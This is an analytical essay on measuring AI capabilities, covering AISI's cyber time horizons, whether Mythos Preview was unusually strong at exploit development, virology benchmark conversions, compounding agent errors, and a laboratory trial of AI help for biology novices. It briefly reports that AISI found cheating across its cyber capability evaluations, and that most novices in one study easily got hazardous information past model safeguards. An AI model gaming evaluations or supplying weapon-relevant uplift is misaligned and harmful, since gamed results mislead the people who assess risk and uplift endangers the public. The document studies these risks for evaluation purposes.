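AISI also calculates time horizons from its short security tasks. It sorts these tasks by the experience they require, from a technical background with little security knowledge to ten or more years in the field. It usually reports horizons for 80% success, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. All these trends are based on a small number of models. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was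 left out, but the November estimate was based on even fewer models.

AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or about every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The similar rates for security and software work suggest that models were improving at both about equally fast. They don't show which skill was ahead, because two horizons can double at the same rate while one stays ten times longer than the other.

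The horizons are hard to compare. AISI's suite contains only self-contained security problems, while most of METR's tasks come from other kinds of computing work. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest, and the two organizations tested somewhat different sets of models. Readers can also confuse AISI's 80% horizons with METR's better-known 50% ones. An 80% horizon can be only a fifth as long as a 50% one, so a model equally good at security and software could look five times worse at security.

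The amount of computing that testers allow makes an even bigger difference. AISI normally limited each attempt at a short task to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. It chose a low limit so that it could compare old and new models, knowing this would understate what the new ones could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon went from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

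Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit also helped newer models more than older ones, and it made the growth trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on the token limit testers choose.

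A low token limit can't explain every failure on long tasks, though. Opus 4.6 had the same 100 million tokens on the range as Mythos Preview and still stopped about halfway on average. In March 2026, AISI noted that extra tokens had rarely helped until recently, because many models lost track of where they were or couldn't recover from a failed attempt.

The 14-hour figure is an uncertain extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low limit. In May, AISI said that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. In July, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which adds to the doubt about exact scores.

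### Was Mythos Preview unusually good at cyber?

In 2025, models' performance in security varied mainly with task length. They solved puzzles quickly but did poorly on long exercises. Mythos Preview also finished the long exercise, which raises the question of whether it was further ahead in security than in general ability.

The usual measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In his May 2026 essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam and says that Mythos Preview is "not actually far off trend" on this index.

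Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds a separate index from about fifteen security benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

These results suggest a model with roughly the expected general ability but unusually strong security skills. A plausible reason is that in security, as in programming and mathematics, a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. Marcus expects recent techniques to work best in such fields. AISI's experiments with token limits fit this explanation, since more tokens helped a great deal on security and software tasks, but every model soon stopped improving on a set of health questions. GPT-5.5, from a different company,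 also beat the cyber trend within weeks of Mythos Preview, which further supports the explanation.

Skeptics reply that the spike comes largely from which version people tested and which tests they used. Several early comparisons put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview level. In AISI's results, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. At that point, GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step range twice in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview had completed it three times. *How good is Mythos?* concludes that the two were clearly tied on all of AISI's tests.

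According to Epoch AI, some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks that were close to saturated. Newer, harder benchmarks separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. On CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks on which several models from 2025 and early 2026 scored zero, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

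A stronger objection is that access and money may explain the apparent leap in finding software weaknesses. Epoch AI distinguishes this skill from developing exploits, which its index mostly measures. The evidence for a leap in discovery was a surge in reported vulnerabilities. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given selected companies early access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their own code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that the jump in exploit development was real and that the size of any jump in discovery is unclear.

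The general score is the weaker half of the argument for a spike. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report that accompanies a model) put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points is about five months of progress. If Anthropic's version is right, Mythos Preview was five months ahead in general and seven months ahead in security, a difference well within the error of the cyber estimate. The difference is closer to the full seven months if Naam's graph is right. The two versions use different benchmarks, and Anthropic compares the model only with its own earlier models.

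Mythos Preview was almost certainly well ahead of the trend at developing exploits and carrying out long simulated attacks. Whether it was unusually good at them for a model of its general ability is much less certain. An average over many fields would hide such a strength, because even a large gain on a few security benchmarks raises it only slightly.

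## Do expert answers and short task horizons really conflict?

Task length may explain most of the contradiction in o3's results. A virology question takes a specialist minutes, and a model with a two-hour time horizon should usually complete tasks that short. If so, the expert score and the short horizon reflect the same ability.

### Converting a virology score into a time horizon

We can test this argument with METR's logistic curve. Suppose a question on the Virology Capabilities Test is a 15-minute task. o3's horizon of 121 minutes is about eight times as long, or three doublings. With a slope of 0.6, the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is a chance of about 86%. So a model with o3's horizon should do well on such questions.

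o3 actually scored only 43.8%. Applying the same formula in reverse gives a horizon of about three quarters of the question's length, or 11 minutes if the questions take 15. By this estimate, o3 was much worse at virology than at software, although it beat nearly all the virologists.

That estimate understates o3's ability, because most of the virologists' answers were wrong too. A question that only one in five specialists gets right in 15 minutes is harder than one that they all get right in that time. METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* accounts for this by dividing the time by the success rate, which gives the expected time until somebody succeeds. The virologists averaged 22.1%, so a 15-minute question counts as a 68-minute task.

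| Assumed time per question | o3's predicted score, from its software horizon | Horizon implied by its real score | The same, corrected for virologists' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 11 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 22 minutes | 102 minutes |

Zhang and colleagues reported that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the last two rows are the most relevant. In those rows, o3's virology horizon is roughly 50 to 100 minutes. METR's 95% interval for o3's horizon on computer tasks was 74 to 201 minutes, so the two horizons may well have been the same.

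These numbers are rough because the virologists may have finished well within the limit, the slope comes from software tasks, and the correction assumes that another virologist would eventually give the answer in the key. But the deflationary argument still holds, because nothing in o3's virology score requires more ability than its software horizon suggests. The score looks so impressive mainly because specialists find the questions very hard.

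This argument still doesn't explain why a good answer is a sign of wider competence in a virologist but not in a model.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's July 2025 study applied the same conversion to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and whatever it could find about how long the tasks take people. It ran no new experiments. When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. When it had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that made the average predicted success rate match that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method.

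The human times were often improvised. For a set of contest mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. The results are therefore accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

Even so, when tasks are measured by how long they take people, models were about equally advanced at answering hard questions and finishing software projects. In early 2025, their time horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and were doubling every two to six months. The virology estimate above falls in the same range.

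On visual computer use tasks, such as finding a setting in a desktop program or filling in a web form, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, about one to three minutes. More than 75% of the 550 failures examined in the paper introducing OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The models often had a sound plan but missed the button. But METR points out that models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture, so inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the short horizons. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others but were roughly two years behind.

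Models may be even further behind on physical tasks. In January 2026, a researcher who co-wrote METR's time-horizon work estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. At the other extreme, a chess engine arguably has a horizon of years.

In the 2025 evidence, the sharpest division was between problems a model can handle as text and tasks that depend on seeing and acting, rather than between expert knowledge and autonomous work. A single "general" horizon measured on software would have hidden this division and overstated how well the models could use a computer with a mouse.

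### When length says little about difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the model. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that took experts longer. This was barely true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored high on short and long questions alike. The relationship between time and success nearly disappeared as models approached the maximum score.

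The horizon then depends almost entirely on the slope. Suppose a model scores 85% on questions that take an expert 30 minutes and that it can't get right by guessing. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 3.7 hours. With a slope of 0.25 it is 61 hours, and with a slope of 0.1 it is about 83,000 hours, or 40 working years. METR drops a result if the slope is below 0.25, because doubling a task's length then raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

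METR lists errors in the answer key as one possible cause of a flatter slope on GPQA Diamond, since even the best models would miss the affected questions, whether those take people a long or short time. The slope could also be flatter because a question can take a person longer without being harder for a model, such as when the person has to look up an obscure fact that the model has already learned.

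Other measures of a task's size are also poor guides to its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If video length counted as task length, these scores would imply an implausibly long horizon, but a question about an hour-long video doesn't take an hour of work if the answer depends on two short scenes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it, and METR doesn't know why.

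This weakens the virology conversion, which assumed that longer virology questions are harder for models by about as much as longer software tasks are. METR listed ProtocolQA, which tests for errors in laboratory protocols, among the benchmarks it would like to examine in this way. Until someone does that for the hazardous parts of biology, it is safer to report a model's percentage score and how it compares with specialists than a time horizon in minutes.

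### Why long tasks are harder

Errors compound on any long task, as they did in the 32-step attack on a simulated network. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the simplest case, in which a model gets each step right with probability p and can't repair a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the results are:

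- 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- 500 steps: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

This model would look like an expert on ten-step questions and almost useless on a 500-step project. The longest task it completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step multiplies the horizon by ten. This helps explain how horizons could grow so quickly between 2025 and 2026 while scores on expert questions rose slowly.

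Correcting mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but detects and fixes half of them, its effective error rate is 0.5% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 61% |

People who do long projects also make mistakes, but they test things, notice when a result looks odd and go back. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found signs that models were learning to do this. After reading transcripts of failed runs, the researchers concluded that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much more often than an older GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. The agents still struggled without clear feedback from their environment.

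Sinha and colleagues also tested execution on its own, in a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

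The models also became less accurate as they went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when that record contained wrong answers than when it was correct, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Making the models larger didn't eliminate the effect, but Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

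In a second experiment, models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 makes about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. Both would answer a ten-step question correctly more than 99% of the time, so no ordinary test would tell them apart. Adding up numbers is very different from running a project, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, but the experiment shows that short questions can fail to reveal a large difference in endurance.

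### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

If errors simply compound, agents should fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. A model's horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

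Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he explained that an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Hamilton fitted a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 2 to the power −(t/h)ᵏ, where h is the 50% horizon and a k of 1 would mean a constant failure rate. The fitted k was about 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed.

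The difference between those two values partly explains why we can infer more from a person's good answer than from a model's. If a model and a group of people have the same 50% horizon, the formula gives the model an 84% chance of success on tasks a tenth as long, and the people 74%. On tasks ten times as long, the model's chance is 6% and the people's is 20%. The model's chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer, which a comparison of 50% horizons alone would miss.

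However, comparing models with the human curve may be misleading. The curve pools people of different abilities, and the strongest would keep succeeding on tasks too long for the others. Some people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as not trying very hard.

Pooling also distorts the models' results, because tasks of the same length aren't equally likely to make an agent fail. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have one of eight hours, the agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply 34% on two-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 45%, because almost all the remaining successes come from the tasks with the eight-hour half-life. The failure rate seems to decline although it is constant within every task.

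Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of METR's or Hamilton's kind, however well measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. If the curve is shallow enough, it can't rule out a constant or falling rate either. Zhao proposes using repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds. For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found that both runs succeeded more often than that. This suggests that the failure rate rises with task length, the opposite of Ord's revised view. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that failures accelerate as agents take more steps of their own choosing.

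Zhao's result is fragile, though. In METR's newer data, it held for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Another explanation is that tasks may get harder for agents faster than the human times suggest. Separating the two explanations would require running agents on shortened versions of the same task. Agents clearly succeed less often on long tasks, but we don't yet know whether they become more or less reliable as they work. The answer matters most for work that has to be dependable. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give horizons at 99% reliability that differ by a factor of twenty.

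### What training might explain

Compounding errors explain why any imperfect agent does worse on long tasks, but not why models are so good at the expert steps. The usual explanation is that models learn from an enormous amount of text. A model can absorb more virology papers than any virologist could read, but few people record hour by hour how they finished a project.

The order in which abilities appeared fits this account. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, already had eight points for general knowledge but none for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 had nine for knowledge and seven for reasoning. This is only circumstantial evidence. A proper test would be to train similar models on different mixtures of text and compare their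 scores on each ability.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. On a long project, a model has only what fits in its working text or in notes it has made, so it can't remember what went wrong last week as a person would. This could plausibly hold models back on long tasks, but GPT-5 still had a horizon of more than three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12. METR's tasks require little background, so poor memory may matter less on them than on other long tasks.

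Training rewards are another possible explanation. Developers improve models by rewarding answers that a program can confirm are right, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that passes tests. METR warns that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material, so benchmarks of such tasks probably overstate the models' abilities. Training on these rewards would explain why contest mathematics and self-contained software advanced together, and why agents did worse when feedback was unclear, but nobody has shown that the rewards caused this pattern.

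The best-supported explanations are narrower. When Sinha and colleagues changed the record of past errors, accuracy changed too, which is direct evidence that the record affects it, at least in models without built-in reasoning. OSWorld traced most of the failures it examined to misplaced clicks. Both weaknesses are specific to particular generations of models, and developers can fix them without adding expertise.

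### Measuring how uneven a model is

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to quantify how uneven a model's abilities are. They work at Google DeepMind but present the proposal as their own opinion, not company policy.

They begin by converting each score into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the model and the human average on that task:

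z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They clip each z-score to between −3 and 3, so that one extraordinary result, such as a chess engine's, doesn't dominate the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores and ranges from 0 to 3. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a J of 0, as does one equally far below them.

Their example uses the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

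| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average z is 0.49 and each score is about 1.50 from it, so J is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average is 1.38 and J is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its scores on these two tasks are more even.

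Two tasks can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. If we added an imaginary third task on which both models score at the floor of −3, J would be 2.05 for the older model and 2.19 for the newer one, making the newer model more uneven than the older one.

Score ceilings also distort the index. Gemini 3 Pro was already within one point of a perfect score on the AIME, so almost all further progress would have to come from the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, no matter how uneven its performance was on harder problems.

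J would be difficult to calculate for the gap this section began with. o3 beat 94% of the virologists, which is a z of about 1.55 if their scores followed a bell curve. But a z for long tasks requires the average and spread of people's results on those tasks, and METR has only a few human attempts at each. Even with good data, a tester couldn't judge danger from J, because the same value could come from a peak in poetry or in virology. The profile of separate z-scores is therefore the more useful half of the proposal.

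### Do models that do well on one test do well on the rest?

Morris and colleagues compare models with people. Models seem to differ much less from one another in what they are good at than they do from people. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean that they put the models in exactly the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

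These figures probably overstate how well benchmarks agree on models released around the same time. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart correctly. Benchmarks can disagree more when they cover only a year or so of releases.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal-component analysis to look for the patterns behind such correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next-best sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics and programming, so it is reasonable to call it general capability.

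The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks for their general level but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the other end. The analyst thinks Anthropic probably made Claude this way on purpose.

A strong general component has two possible explanations. A single underlying ability may drive performance everywhere, so that a model that improves at programming also improves at virology. Or the abilities may be separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once. In that case, a developer could push one field well ahead of the rest by concentrating on it. The Claude pattern slightly favours the second explanation, as Epoch AI says, but it doesn't settle the question.

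Earlier work found that models with more general ability also had more hazardous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from twelve common benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results. They then compared the capability scores with results on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer. More capable models scored lower on tests of weaponization risk, meaning they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

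This evidence is historical. The models ranged from tiny ones to the best open models of early 2024, and none resembled a modern reasoning agent. Across a range that wide, a model that knows more chemistry will generally know more dangerous chemistry too, but that doesn't show that two leading models with equal general scores would be equally dangerous.

Even when scores on two benchmarks are highly correlated, a model can do much better on one than on the other. If the scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.73, a model that was exactly average on one benchmark would still have about a 7% chance of ranking in the top sixth on the other. Anyone testing dozens of models a year would expect to see a few like this.

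Correlations also can't reveal a strength that all models share. If every model were better at virology than at long projects by the same amount, the two tests would rank the models identically, even though their profile would look very strange beside a virologist's. A tester could allow for a shared strength by lowering the pass level of a general screen. A strength that only one model has is harder to deal with, because the model's general score doesn't reveal it.

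## Can expertise without autonomy cause serious harm?

A model that can't manage a long project may still be dangerous, because a person can manage the project instead. The person plans, does the physical work, carries on after failures, and asks the model only for the knowledge they lack. The model only has to answer questions one at a time, as o3 did in the virology test.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder. The rungs include training, money, equipment and materials. The attacker may already have some of them, and a model can add some of the missing ones. The risk a model creates therefore depends on what its user already has. An explanation of uranium enrichment would be of little use to someone without centrifuges,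 but a state with its own nuclear engineers might benefit from help with their calculations.

### How developers word their biological thresholds

Most developers reason in the same way when they set a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous capability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the wording in force in December 2025. These are some of the thresholds that cover biological weapons:

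| Developer | Threshold | Whom the model would be helping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| OpenAI | High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Microsoft | High | An expert working on a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person working on a known one |
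| Meta | Outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill |
| G42 | Biological threats | Someone with only introductory biology experience, among others |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. None of these thresholds depends on how long the model can work alone, so a model with a horizon of a few minutes could cross one if its answers were good enough. The clearest exception is OpenAI's higher level, Critical, which a model can reach either by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the whole process itself through connected laboratory equipment, without human intervention.

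OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, so similar advice from older chatbots doesn't make a model harmless. One of Meta's scenarios requires that low-skilled people can "consistently execute" complex laboratory work, which no set of written questions can establish.

### Why a narrow specialist might add little

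Morris and colleagues argue that catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, requires combining domain knowledge with reasoning and coding. They therefore see a rise in a model's general ability as a warning sign, and think that models with very low general ability are unlikely to do much damage even if they excel in a few fields.

Biologists often note, as Olvera does in *Tacit Knowledge*, that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, but the skill to carry them out is scarce. People acquire that skill by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Better instructions would then solve only a small part of the problem.

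Both arguments are right that an attack needs many skills, but the model doesn't need all of them if the attacker has the rest. The arguments are therefore strongest when the attacker is a novice, who lacks most of the skills the model lacks, and weakest when the attacker is a trained biologist.

People can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how dangerous it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets the knowledge right and also manages everything else, that the two are independent, and that the model helps only with the knowledge. A novice has a 5% chance of the first and a 2% chance of the second, so the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the model raises the first chance to 50%, success becomes ten times as likely, but still only 1%. A biologist starts at 60% and 30%, which gives an 18% chance of success. If the model raises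 the 60% to 90%, the chance of success becomes 27%, only one and a half times as high. The novice's chance grows by the larger factor, but the biologist's rises by 9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the novice. Which increase matters more depends on how many people of each kind would try.

### Who carries out the long task?

How much a general time horizon reveals about the danger depends on whether the model is the one doing the long task.

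| Threat model | Who carries out the long task | Is a general time horizon informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with advice | The novice | Barely. The advice has to be right, and the novice has to be able to use it. |
| Expert with advice | The expert | Barely. The model has to know something useful that the expert doesn't. |
| Person running an agent | The agent, in stretches, with a person setting goals and checking results | Partly. A longer horizon means the person has to step in less often. |
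| Model alone | The model | Yes, although a horizon measured on software may not apply in other fields. |

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Only the first of these cases has had a large test in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

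Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received training only in safety and how to use AI models. The available models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

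Participants with models also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who drops out early in a task counts against their group at every later step.

### What the null result rules out

So few people completed the core tasks that one or two more could have changed the result. If two more people with models had completed them, the ratio of their group's success rate to the other group's would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, turning a small apparent decrease in success into a small apparent increase. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

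The researchers had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The ratio of those rates, 2.15, is inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out the relative effect it was designed to find. Using the success rate observed in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

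The trial is much more informative about the absolute rate. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for novices like these, with those models and that much time, is unlikely to be above about 13%. This is strong evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn a typical undergraduate into a competent virologist in two months.

For a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. Its estimate is that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a fivefold one is very unlikely.

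According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial of the same kind found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect.

Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and these extra steps would make success rarer. But the 39 four-hour sessions add up to about four working weeks, and a determined attacker could spend far longer.

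### Were the novices short of skill or of good advice?

An obvious reading of the trial is that the models gave the novices expert knowledge, but the novices lacked the manual skill to use it. That would support Olvera's view, and it would mean that better answers from later models wouldn't help novices much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined one task in which participants had to make a choice at the computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants with LLM access who began this task as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several options at once, and their notebooks showed that they later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

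If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the rest of the work. But at least 31 people began their last attempt with a plan that couldn't have succeeded, however well they carried it out. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times for its article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers.

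So the models had less usable expertise than their virology scores implied, at least when a novice described the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. If that is right, repeating the trial could show a larger benefit even with no change in novices' manual skills.

Those skills may also be a weaker barrier than Olvera suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn routine manual laboratory techniques in weeks, while developing the expert judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine techniques, and much of their argument depends on this claim.

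The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But almost nobody completed the whole core sequence, so a beginner who can learn each technique in weeks can't necessarily combine them. Models score best at diagnosing failures, which Jia and colleagues agree takes years to learn, so that is where a model could most plausibly help.

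### Larger effects on paper

Novices gain much more from models when the work stays on a computer. Zhang and colleagues found that, on eight sets of biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting hazardous information from the models despite the safeguards.

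The large relative gain started from a very low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even assisted novices got most answers wrong. However, according to the Hindustan Times, assisted novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than the virologists' average.

Musheno cites another study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. The increase in probability would be smaller. If 20% of people succeeded without the model, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with it, a success rate 2.7 times as high.

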